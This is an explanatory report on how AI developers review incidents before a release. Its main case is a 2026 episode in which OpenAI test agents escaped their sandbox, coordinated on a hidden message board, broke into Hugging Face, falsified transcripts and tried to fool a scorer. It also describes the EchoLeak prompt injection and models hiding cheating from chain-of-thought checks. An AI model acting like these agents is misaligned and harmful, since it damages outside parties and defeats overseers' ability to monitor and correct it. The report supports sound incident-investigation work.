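# Post-incident review at AI developers when a new model release is close

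## What is a post-incident review, and what makes one meaningful?

A post-incident review, which engineers also call a post-mortem, is a structured inquiry into what went wrong, why it happened, and what must change. Aviation and medicine have long used these reviews. Software companies adopted them later, and AI developers now conduct them when a model does something it should not have done.

An incident here means an event in which a model, or the system around it, caused harm or acted outside what its developer had authorised. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Others define these terms differently, and Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared the definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The European Union's AI Act mainly covers harm that has already happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also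 includes events that nearly caused harm. The wider definition suits a review better, because a near miss can expose the same faults as an accident before anyone gets hurt.

AI developers release models often, so an incident may happen days or weeks before a planned launch. The people who have to find out what went wrong then face release pressure (from the planned launch, a competitor or a revenue target). Whether they can finish in the time left depends on what the work involves.

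### Containment, review, corrective action, verification

Containment means the immediate steps that stop an incident, such as switching off an agent or restoring an earlier version of a model. Staff take these steps before they know the causes. In the review, they look for the causes and decide on corrective actions, which are changes with an owner and a date. Verification means testing whether a corrective action prevents the behaviour it targets.

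An example in Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of the company's workbook on keeping large online services running, shows that the benefit of a review can come years after the incident. Engineers were retiring one rack of machines when the automation failed partway, so they ran it again. On the second run the list of machines to wipe came back empty, and the software treated the empty list as "no filter" when it should have done nothing. Within minutes it had erased the disks of every machine of that type worldwide. Reinstalling the machines took two days, and few users noticed. Engineers then spent several weeks auditing the automation and adding checks. Three years later a similar incident occurred, and the checks kept it much smaller.

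Containment is easy to mistake for a solution because the bad behaviour has visibly stopped. On day three, someone could honestly have said that Google had dealt with the outage, since the service was back. But the weeks of corrective work had barely begun, and the hardest test of that work was three years away.

### The steps of a review

Someone first has to decide that an event deserves a review. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering*, recommends setting the criteria before any incident occurs. Typical triggers are any loss of data, or a monitoring failure that meant a person had to discover the problem manually. If the criteria are already written down, nobody has to argue for a review in the week before a launch.

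A meaningful review depends on preserved records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what investigators need when the system involved is an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks by itself using tools such as a browser. It calls for the full activity log, with the agent's instructions, the web pages and other material it took in, its actions with their times, and its chain of thought (the written reasoning a model produces before it acts or answers). It also calls for a change log for every model version and the state of each tool before, during and after its use. Investigators need the exact model version because they may have to re-run the event under the same conditions.

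These records expire. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and, under agreements with some approved customers, stored nothing. Sidhu and colleagues add records that are easier to forget: who approved a change, which safeguards were supposed to be in place, what risks people had assumed, and how a worried employee could escalate. A developer that postpones the analysis until after a launch still has to preserve all of these records immediately.

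A meaningful review reconstructs the timeline of the incident. For an agent, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for AI insurance, calls for a reconstruction that includes the agent's tool calls and the points where it could have acted differently, as well as the final harmful output. Investigators infer what the logs don't record. The review also needs a timeline of what staff saw, what they expected and when they understood what was happening.

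A post-incident review can require little work from frontline staff. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) adapts the hospital morbidity and mortality conference, where doctors go over deaths and complications, to failures of clinical AI. A clinician records what the AI tool produced, what a safe output would have been, what happened to the patient and how anyone noticed the failure. The clinician only has to trigger the review and start preserving the evidence, and someone else does the technical investigation.

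A post-incident review looks for **contributing causes**, the technical, organisational or training conditions without which the incident would have been less likely or less severe. Finding them is the hardest part of a review, and the sections below discuss why.

**Choosing corrective actions.** Google gives a bad and a good example of a post-mortem for the disk outage. In the bad one, two actions begin with "Improve" and "Make better", all the actions have the same priority, and the only preventive one is to make people less error-prone. In the good one, each action has an owner, a priority and an end state that somebody can check, such as an alert that fires when more than a set share of the machines drops out of service.

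A meaningful post-incident review includes verifying that the resulting changes work. Tracking an action to completion shows only that somebody made the change. For a model, verification means putting it back into the situation that went wrong, and into variations of it, to see what it does.

In a meaningful review, the team records its findings and shares them. At Google, a group of senior engineers checks each draft to see whether the team kept the key data, looked deeply enough for causes, and made a suitable plan. The finished document then goes to every colleague who could use it.

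Google gives two pieces of advice about time that look opposed. The good post-mortem went round less than a week after the incident closed, while the bad one took four months, and the incident recurred in the meantime. Yet Google also warns that overloaded teams write poor post-mortems, and that incomplete actions make a recurrence "far more likely". The two fit together if they apply to different steps. People's memories fade within days, so the interviews have to happen immediately, whatever else is going on. Analysis and verification take as long as the fault requires. (Google's one week is also for a fault in ordinary software, where an engineer can point to the offending line.)

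### Blameless review

The people who know most about an incident are usually the ones whose actions contributed to it. John Allspaw, then an engineering leader at the online marketplace Etsy, based his case for blameless review on this. Etsy (2016) dates his original post to 2012, and he later republished it on his own site, Kitchen Soap, as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. In a blameless review, engineers can describe what they did, expected and assumed without fear of punishment. If they fear punishment, they leave things out, so management knows less about how the work really gets done, hidden faults stay hidden, and somebody else makes the same mistake.

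Allspaw denies that this frees anyone from responsibility. He gives the engineer who made the error a large part in designing the remedy, because that engineer knows the most about the error. He also wants reviewers to ask why an action made sense to the person at the time, since a list of what people should have done does not explain what they did.

His post is mostly about engineers doing hands-on work. Close to a release, the decisions that matter may be made by managers, such as setting the launch date or shortening a test. A blameless review can cover these too. For example, "The company set the date before the tests had finished" identifies a cause without accusing anyone. Reviewers who leave such decisions out to spare feelings misunderstand what "blameless" means.

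### Why one root cause is too few

MIT's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of slides from a 2016 course on system safety, uses the term "root cause seduction" for the usual mistake of believing in a single cause, which gives an illusion of control. That cause tends to be an operator's error or a broken part. The organisation fixes it but not the process that produced it, and that process goes on to produce the next error or failure. Google still uses the phrase "root cause", but it allows for several and asks teams to look across the whole system.

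CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is Nancy Leveson's method for analysing accidents, which it treats as failures of control. Analysts name the hazard and the rule that should have prevented it, then draw the structure of people, machines and organisations that was supposed to enforce the rule. They start with the physical events and work upwards. For each part of the structure, they ask what it was responsible for, what it did that was unsafe, what it wrongly assumed, and in what circumstances. They then look at how the parts communicated and how the structure had changed over time, and only after that write recommendations. They also set up a way to check whether the changes worked.

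The MIT slides apply this to Comair flight 5191, which in 2006 tried to take off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, one too short for the aircraft. The official probable cause was the crew's failure to use the available cues and cross-check their position. The investigators also cited the crew's off-topic conversation and a gap in federal rules on runway crossings. Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot and human factors expert, used CAST to look further into the causes. He found that the airport chart did not match the taxi route during construction. The airport had faxed a local notice to the airline, but the airline's internal process left it out of the crew's papers. One controller was doing two jobs because the guidance that called for two people existed only by word of mouth. The pilots were talking because Comair was in bankruptcy and demanding large wage concessions. Retraining pilots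 would have fixed none of these problems. Nelson's analysis was also a thesis, which suggests how much work a review this deep can take.

MIT (IC)3's *Cyber Safety* (2015) later applied the method to the theft of payment card data from the retailer TJX. Carnegie Mellon University's *Applications of CAST to AI Incidents* (2025) applies it to AI incidents.

### Causes to look for in an AI agent

CAST explains how to search and leaves open what kinds of fault an AI agent can have. Ezell and colleagues propose three categories.

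- **System factors** are choices in development that stay the same wherever the agent runs: the training data and human feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools.
- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular occasion. The task may be vague or contradict another instruction, a tool may be faulty or give more access than the job needs, or the information may be wrong or malicious.
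- **Cognitive errors** are visible flaws in what the agent does: it overlooks something, misreads its significance, chooses badly or carries out a sound plan incorrectly. The term implies nothing about a human-like mind.

An incident normally has all three kinds of cause. In the EchoLeak case of 2025, researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Copilot's scaffolding had not filtered out the instructions (system), an attacker could place them in an inbox the assistant read (context), and the model followed them (cognitive error). Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether the model failed to recognise the instructions as untrusted or recognised this and still complied. These two faults may need different remedies, and telling them apart requires the internal records.

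The scheme has no separate category for the developer's own organisational decisions, which is odd because the paper cites an aviation classification that has organisational influences as one of its four levels. This category is the least safe to omit from a review near a release, so this report adds it to the other three.

### What is different about AI models

Some faults in an AI product are easy to trace. In May 2025 somebody changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, and it began raising a political topic in unrelated conversations. Anyone who can read the prompt can find such a change and undo it. Behaviour learned in training is harder to trace. In April 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, updated its model GPT-4o and found that it had become excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI could only hypothesise that several changes, each of which had looked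 beneficial, had combined to cause the problem.

Training can also undermine a fix. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI experiment in which heavily penalising models for reasoning about cheating in their chain of thought could lead them to hide the misbehaviour. The fix would have passed a check that read only the chain of thought. Even without such penalties, the written reasoning does not always match what drives the output, so verification has to test what the model does.

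Models from one developer also tend to share training data, RL tasks, monitoring, and the machines they run on during tests. If the cause of an incident lies in one of these shared parts, it can also affect the developer's other models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), for instance, treats the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as evidence of gaps in OpenAI's protections and monitoring during internal testing.

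Many agents working for days can leave more text than any team can read, so investigators search it with automated tools, including other AI models. These tools miss things. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That figure is for detecting incidents, and tools may do better or worse at reading logs afterwards, but it is a reason for people to check samples by hand. Outside investigators are also delayed by having to obtain access and permissions, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues for arranging these before an incident.

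### The test of a meaningful review

A post-incident review is meaningful if it explains what caused the incident, including the organisation's own decisions, if somebody has verified its fixes, and if its findings can still change the next release.

Outside observers most often fault reviews for how they explain causes. The Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026) notes that regulators in several countries doubt whether organisations learn from incidents, and that they want analyses that reach underlying causes. Until someone verifies a fix, the developer can only guess that it works, though the guess may be a good one. Findings can change a release only while somebody still has the authority and time to delay, alter or cancel it. The firmest way to ensure this is a release condition, which is something the developer must show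 before it may release a model. Meeting a legal deadline for reporting an incident is a weaker safeguard, since an early report may contain only a likely cause.

How much work the test demands depends on what the next release is.

- **The model involved in the incident.** Every cause bears on the release, including whatever the model learned in training.
- **A relative of that model**, with some of the same training data, RL tasks or starting point. It may have learned the same behaviour, and the developer has to test whether it did.
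- **An unrelated model built and tested on the same systems.** The learned behaviour does not carry over. Faults in the test machines, the monitoring and the approval process do.

In an invented example, a coding agent opens a customer database without authorization during an internal test, and staff cut off its access the same hour. The company's next launch is eight days away. By day four the reviewers have identified three contributing causes. The first is that the test machines could reach live customer systems. The second, which made the first possible, is that a manager had approved removing a barrier in spring to speed up testing, and nobody had asked the security team. The third is that the agent had scored well in RL for finishing tasks by any route. By day six engineers have restored the barrier, and the company has a rule that the security team must approve such changes. On days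 seven and eight the engineers try to reach the live systems from every test machine and fail each time. The new rule hasn't been tested yet, so they add a daily automatic check on the barrier.

If the launch is a speech transcription model, trained separately but tested on those machines, eight days were enough. The causes that could affect it have been explained and the fix verified, and if one of the attempts on day eight had succeeded, the company could still have called off the launch. If the launch is the coding agent itself, the RL scoring is still unchanged after those eight days. Changing it, retraining the agent and testing it on unfamiliar tasks might take another month, and until then the company has a plausible theory and a plan. For a sister model trained on the same RL tasks, the answer depends on whether it takes an unauthorised route when that is the quickest way to complete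 a task, which the company could test within the week.

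## How long does it take to review an incident involving a frontier model?

The published cases suggest that a developer needs a day or two to stop an incident involving a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) and form a first theory about it, and about a month to establish what happened. It takes longer to explain how training produced the behaviour and to verify the fixes, but these cases don't show how much longer.

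Most of the evidence comes from one incident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI reviewed the incident itself and invited in METR, a non-profit that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own technical report.

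For comparison, METR reported earlier in 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents, in a planned exercise to find weaknesses.

| Review | Length | Staff | Material | Left open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's response to an outage that its agents caused | Two days, 5 to 7 July | Incident responders | One compromised internal service | What the agents' messages to one another meant |
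| Wijk and colleagues, as first planned | Two days on the premises | Three investigators | About 280 transcripts, and the full message board only on the last day | How much of the attack the records covered |
| Wijk and colleagues, as completed | Six days on the premises, within 28 days | The same three, who also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers | About 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files | The origin in training, the wider pattern, the safeguards, the planned fixes |
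| OpenAI's own review | 37 days from attribution to report | OpenAI staff and outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike | OpenAI's internal records | How OpenAI should respond to such incidents in training and testing |
| METR's test at Anthropic (no incident) | Three weeks | One person | Part of the monitoring and security systems | The rest of those systems |

The two-day response ended when OpenAI resumed its tests, and the attack on Hugging Face began four days later. The outside investigation was also short for its subject. Three people spent six days on OpenAI's premises, a total of 18 person-days. That is only slightly more than the 15 or so working days that one METR employee had to review part of Anthropic's monitoring.

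### Three visits to OpenAI

The investigators reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started at 6:30 that evening. They worked from transcripts, which each log one agent's actions and chain of thought, and from what they call the message board. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but the agents had found a way to leave one another messages on an internal server.

The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had picked out and about 150,000 entries from the board. When they asked for more, OpenAI gave them about 200 more transcripts and, late on the last day, the whole board of about 1.2 million entries. Most of these were fragments of files that agents had split up to post. The investigators wrote in their draft that they could not draw confident conclusions, because they did not know how OpenAI had assembled the material or how much was missing, and they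 had barely had time to look at the full board.

On 5 and 6 August the investigators returned to measure how much activity was missing from the transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the author of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity, so the investigators had been studying the attack without records of most of the agents involved.

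For the last visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time a simple search had identified the agents that used the board in the relevant week. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that posted them and identified an author for six more.

This visit changed their account a good deal. They learned that agents had falsified parts of the transcripts, and that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in a project, was the name of an agent that had coordinated the work of hundreds of others.

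The investigators spent six of the 28 days between agreement and publication on site. OpenAI had a draft to comment on and mark for removals for about ten days, spread over several periods. In the longest of these, from 7 to 12 August, it also repeated the sampling test and collected more transcripts. On 3 August, the investigators had asked for a broader set of records but offered to continue without it. OpenAI accepted that offer, saying that reconstructing the full set would take substantial time. Twelve days later, the investigators received something close to what they had wanted. A developer can shorten such a wait by keeping its logs searchable and ready to hand over before an incident happens.

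### What they found

About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30 to 40% of the test's target programs cannot be exploited in the way the task demands. Many of the agents on the board had such a task.

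Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task. Their chains of thought show that they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. They put most of their effort into trying to deceive it, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI was not running that check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

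Agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but nearly all of them continued. The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human and none that alerted one. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified records of commands. The falsified records they found were small trials and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

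The explanation of the agents' motive had changed since July. At the end of that month, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gave the motive as theft of the test's solutions, based on OpenAI's early disclosures. A developer that ended its review there might have locked the solutions away and considered the problem solved. But the agents already had a way to produce the answers, and hiding the solutions would not have changed the impossible tasks or the agents' false belief about the scorer, which mattered more.

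### What they could not examine

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and agents continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after 13 July, but the investigators did not examine either of these. Their agreement also did not cover whether the safeguards had worked, how far the security compromise had spread, how well OpenAI was conducting its own investigation, or whether its planned fixes would help. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.

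The investigators also couldn't run the model used by about 95% of the agents in the attack, a research model that OpenAI had not intended for release. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and told the investigators that its own researchers had no access either. This was a sensible way to contain the model, but it ruled out rerunning it, which is one of the most informative experiments in a review.

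The investigators' remit did not cover whether the research model had influenced OpenAI's products indirectly, for example by generating training data for other models. This matters a great deal for later releases, because any products influenced in this way might share some of the research model's behaviour.

### METR's proposal for a full investigation

On 28 July, the day before the agreement, METR published its view of what such an investigation should cover. According to The Decoder, investigators would first establish which models took part in the misbehaviour, under what conditions, with which safeguards active, and how the agents' reasoning developed. They would also ask whether agents had deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the origin of the behaviour, asking whether particular RL runs had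 strengthened it, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address the cause.

METR wants outside researchers to be able to run every model involved in an incident and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts or working copies of the test environments, interviews with staff, and permission to search the training data with AI models, for instance to count how often similar incidents occurred during training. For the deepest investigations, METR adds ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how the resulting model differs. It estimated that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested narrower ones to release basic facts sooner.

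The August investigation was one of the narrower kind. Six of its seven questions closely match questions in the proposal, and OpenAI requested the remaining one, whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues list the questions that were dropped: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour and what might correct it. Someone deciding whether to release a related model would want those answers more than the others.

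### Which parts can go faster

More people and computing power help much more with some parts of a review than with others. Securing the records is most urgent when the agents under review can alter them. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. Wijk and colleagues therefore could not rule out changes to the board, though they thought them unlikely.

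With effort, investigators can build a good timeline from incomplete records. OpenAI's transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent, but not for the actions in between. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent happened to learn the time, such as when it asked its computer for the date, and spaced the other actions evenly between those moments. To test the method, they hid known times and tried to predict them. Half the predictions were within about 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8% were within five minutes, although the worst was off by nine hours. They built the first version during a two-day visit.

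Interviews are quick too, if the staff are available. The investigators spoke to about eight OpenAI researchers on their first visit.

Tracing behaviour to training is much slower. OpenAI writes that the research agents behind the July board had trained while an earlier board and unintended internet access were available. This may have caused the behaviour, since RL would have strengthened the habit of using the board if agents that used it scored better. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported that OpenAI had found evidence that its training inadvertently contributed to the behaviour. But one OpenAI researcher gave the outside investigators another possible explanation, that OpenAI had deliberately trained agents to collaborate in certain cases.

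These explanations could both be true, and they call for different remedies. To tell them apart, researchers would have to find the relevant training episodes, train a version of the model without them (an ablation), and compare the two models. They can split the search across many machines, but the ablation takes as long as the training it repeats, and if the result is unclear, they have to run another.

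Rerunning a model under changed conditions can also separate explanations that look alike in the logs. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues for such follow-up in general, because a harmful action does not by itself show that a model knowingly worked against its developer's intent, and in most published cases closer study has found a more benign reason. Researchers could rerun the July agents with every task solvable, or tell them plainly that no scorer reads the transcripts, and see whether the cheating stops.

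Several of these tests could run at the same time, but each might take days, because many of the original agents ran for days and the behaviour arose from interactions among hundreds of them. Running one agent for an hour might not reproduce it. The developer also needs a secure place to run the tests, and the security of the test environment had failed in July.

A fix can't be verified until it has been made, and changing a model's training takes much longer than adding a barrier around the test machines. In its August report, OpenAI set out a plan for security, monitoring, alignment and incident response, so part of this work was still to be done five weeks after the company had traced the attack to its own agents.

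### AI models as investigators

Nobody could have read the July transcripts in the time available. Many are several million tokens long (a token is a fragment of text, averaging about three quarters of an English word). Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would take a full-time reader about thirty years.

Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI had already released. They ran twelve searches across all the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive humans. The model flagged relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then studied the top-rated examples and some random ones, and wrote up conclusions. OpenAI provided the computation for the whole investigation free, and the investigators valued it at roughly $400,000. OpenAI had to switch off the model's cybersecurity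 filters because they had interfered with the analysis, and by the last visit it had raised the investigators' usage limit tenfold.

The agents made errors that took time to notice. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified commands, and the later search that found 96 cases still missed some. The results also depended on definitions. At least 20% of agents showed an interest in tampering with their transcripts under a narrow reading, and about 50% met looser criteria that also counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer.

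GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to look again, it replied that the first might have overstated the concern because other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

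A more basic objection to using GPT-5.6 Sol as the reader is that it had taken part in the attack, as the model behind about 5% of the agents. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have caught one. Using another developer's model would reduce this worry, but OpenAI would then have to show confidential transcripts to a competitor's system. Running an openly available model on OpenAI's own machines would avoid that problem, though the model might be less capable.

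Even with the analysis agents' help, the work depended on how fast three people could read. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, and on the last visit the investigators did not have time to read and use much of the output from three of the twelve searches, including the one on evading security monitoring. They believe that a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' mistakes, but that without the agents the review would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had.

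Their best protection was to run checks that did not rely on the model's judgement. They asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions and compared them with their own estimates. The random sample of messages worked in a similar way, because anyone can see that an author is missing from the transcripts, however fluent the summary is. Both checks take little effort, and a review team with a week to spare could run them.

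### When a launch needs the same specialists

OpenAI had to fit its own review around other work. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the company promised a thorough review with external advisers and oversight from its Safety and Security Committee. Its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists on 23 July that the investigation was still going on. It had not finished when the outside team arrived a week later, and Wijk and colleagues thank the researchers who made time for them "during an unusually busy period".

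Outside investigators do little to reduce the work of a developer's own specialists and in some ways add to it. OpenAI staff had to collect the extra transcripts, explain how each dataset was created, repeat the sampling test and go through several drafts. Such work likely requires the people who know how the models learned their behaviour and who run the test systems, and the developer needs the same people for safety tests before a launch.

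If a launch takes specialists away from the review, the review is unlikely to stop altogether. Others can keep building the timeline from the logs, but only the specialists can do work such as tracing the behaviour to training and running experiments on the model, so that work stalls. The company may then end up with a detailed account of events that barely explains their causes, which outsiders can mistake for a finished review.

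Outside experts also have competing work. METR published a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June and one of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and worked on the Hugging Face investigation in between. In August it announced about $71 million in new funding commitments, partly for investigating AI incidents, which should allow it to do more of this work at once. But new funding won't produce experienced investigators within weeks, and an incident at one developer can easily coincide with a launch at another.

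### Was the investigation independent?

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report except the scope and terms of their work. It limited the public version to thirty word-for-word excerpts from the agents' chains of thought, while the private version had over a hundred. It also set the dates and controlled access to the records. The investigators took no payment but accepted free computation.

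Critics argue that no other industry would call this arrangement independent, because OpenAI can decline to invite investigators back if it dislikes what they write, and still get credit for being open. Some critics want a neutral body with access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board after a plane crash, and a law that compels developers to cooperate when an incident passes a set severity. They also think that three people were far too few, and that using one of the models involved to read the evidence would fail badly if the models were scheming together.

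Wijk and colleagues say the exercise "sets an excellent precedent". OpenAI gave them access while it was still investigating, shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts and twice invited them back to fill gaps they had pointed out. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted in their text.

They also concede part of the critics' point. They knew their report might make developers less willing to invite outsiders in, and they write that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions.

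The investigators showed independence within their scope. They tested the records OpenAI had chosen for them, found that most of the activity was missing, and told OpenAI, which then supplied nearly all of it. The critics have a stronger case about the scope itself, because OpenAI could keep the training causes and the planned fixes out of the agreement. Legal powers would have let the investigators insist on examining both, but they would still have needed the model, the training data and, by METR's own estimate, weeks or months.

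## What happened when OpenAI patched a fault and resumed work within two days?

In July 2026 OpenAI repaired a server that its AI agents had compromised, and restarted its cybersecurity tests two days after opening the incident. Within about a day the agents had found another way onto the internet, and three days later they had gained access to Hugging Face's systems. Responders had fixed the fault they knew about, but the repair did not address why agents in separate tests were writing to one another, which an OpenAI team had first noticed in late May.

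The dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report and a shorter OpenAI post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 May | Left the first message on an internal server | Nothing known |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the server | Around this time, a team saw agents using the message board and going online without permission |
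| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights on the server | Responders traced an alert to the agents and the board, and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders found the compromise and opened a security incident |
| 6–7 July | Lost the board when OpenAI rebuilt the server | Responders brought the new server online, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
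| 8 July | Regained the internet and built a new board | Nothing known |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nothing known |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator rights in part of OpenAI's cloud | An alert led to an investigation, which connected the agents to Hugging Face on 20 July |

The server was meant to let agents fetch software packages without going online. Agents left messages on it and exploited flaws in its software to gain administrator rights and reach the internet.

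### The warnings in May and June

The board grew out of broken tasks. On 8 May, during training, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task. It depended on linked documents, which the agent couldn't open because OpenAI had blocked its internet access. The agent spent a long time looking for a workaround, failed, and happened to leave a file on the server. Four days later another agent, which was missing a protein database file, deliberately left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own. They didn't have to break into anything because OpenAI had given them all the same login.

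On 26 May, about six weeks before the July breach, OpenAI's agents in a different set of runs used login tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed by mistake, and created a repository on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the breach, and it does not say when its staff found out. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that a coalition of AI researchers has found evidence that OpenAI agents also attacked a popular software service in May.

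OpenAI does not identify the team that saw the board in late May, or say what the team did with the information. By 17 June agents were also exchanging messages on a second server of the same type.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym. The responders recognised that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff nonetheless advised that the test could continue.

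OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. Agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so the responders may have mistaken an alert about agents probing a network for normal test activity. They may also have had no rule for treating messages between separate runs as serious. OpenAI's August plan includes writing such a rule.

### The response of 5 to 7 July

The server went down late on 4 July, a Saturday and a US public holiday. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorised user account and scripts that let agents run commands. They opened a security incident, took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

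Responders had a rebuilt server online about five and a half hours after they opened the incident. They had removed the shared login from new runs and blocked the route agents had used to become administrators. On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which develops the server software. The tests resumed the next day.

OpenAI contained the fault quickly and mostly well. The responders saved the evidence, closed the hole they had found and told the vendor. But the response fell short as a review, both on causes and on verification.

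The responders worked out how the agents had gained administrator rights, but not why they were sending so much traffic or how agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had come to share the same methods. Rebuilding the server also wiped the board, which was the clearest sign of the problem. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the board or of the messages' significance at the time.

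Responders could probably have found one contributing cause quickly. When OpenAI later studied the July board, it compared the tasks that agents discussed there with its records of which tasks any model had ever solved. No model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed, so agents seem to have turned to the board mainly when they were stuck. The comparison needs only the messages and a list of test results. If the preserved storage held the June messages, somebody could have made the same comparison for June in an afternoon, though finding the causes in training would have taken far longer.

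OpenAI's list of events includes three failed attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server. The list doesn't show who made them. If responders did, they had checked the fix against at least a few requests. If agents did, they were already looking for a new way out before the cybersecurity tests had resumed.

At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents were online again, having found another way through the same server software.

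The restart in effect tested the fix. OpenAI put agents back into the situation that had gone wrong, and the fix failed within about a day. Nobody was watching for a failure, and OpenAI learned of it from an alert eleven days later.

### From the restart to the breach

On the afternoon of 8 July, agents started a new message board on the rebuilt server. By the next morning they were running code inside an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had put online. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The first confirmed leak of secrets from Hugging Face's own machines came early on 11 July. Later that day the agents began running commands there, and in less than 13 hours they went from one machine to administrator access across several groups of machines.

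Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer that wanted to know whether its data was safe.

The alert on 19 July came from a different problem. Agents were now attacking OpenAI's internal systems, and the security tool detected odd activity by accounts associated with the server. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, including some belonging to the security tool.

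On 20 July responders searched an outside account where the agents had stored files and found Hugging Face credentials in it. They contacted Hugging Face and learned that the two companies had been investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack, and its own investigators had found the same outside account.

OpenAI made the connection partly by luck. The alert that started the investigation went off only because the agents had interfered with OpenAI's own systems. Without that alert, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn that its fix had failed.

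### More days, or better use of what staff already knew?

More days spent securing the server would probably have achieved little. The agents escaped through a flaw that OpenAI did not know about, less than two days after the new server came online. Engineers can't be sure of finding every such flaw, even with an extra week.

A different kind of work might have prevented the breach, and it would not have taken long. The responders of 27 June had recognised the message board while handling a single alert, so the company already had the most important fact eight days before it opened the security incident. Anyone who put that alert next to the outage would have had a reason to ask how the agents were sharing their methods. (The holiday weekend can't have made it easier to find the people who knew.)

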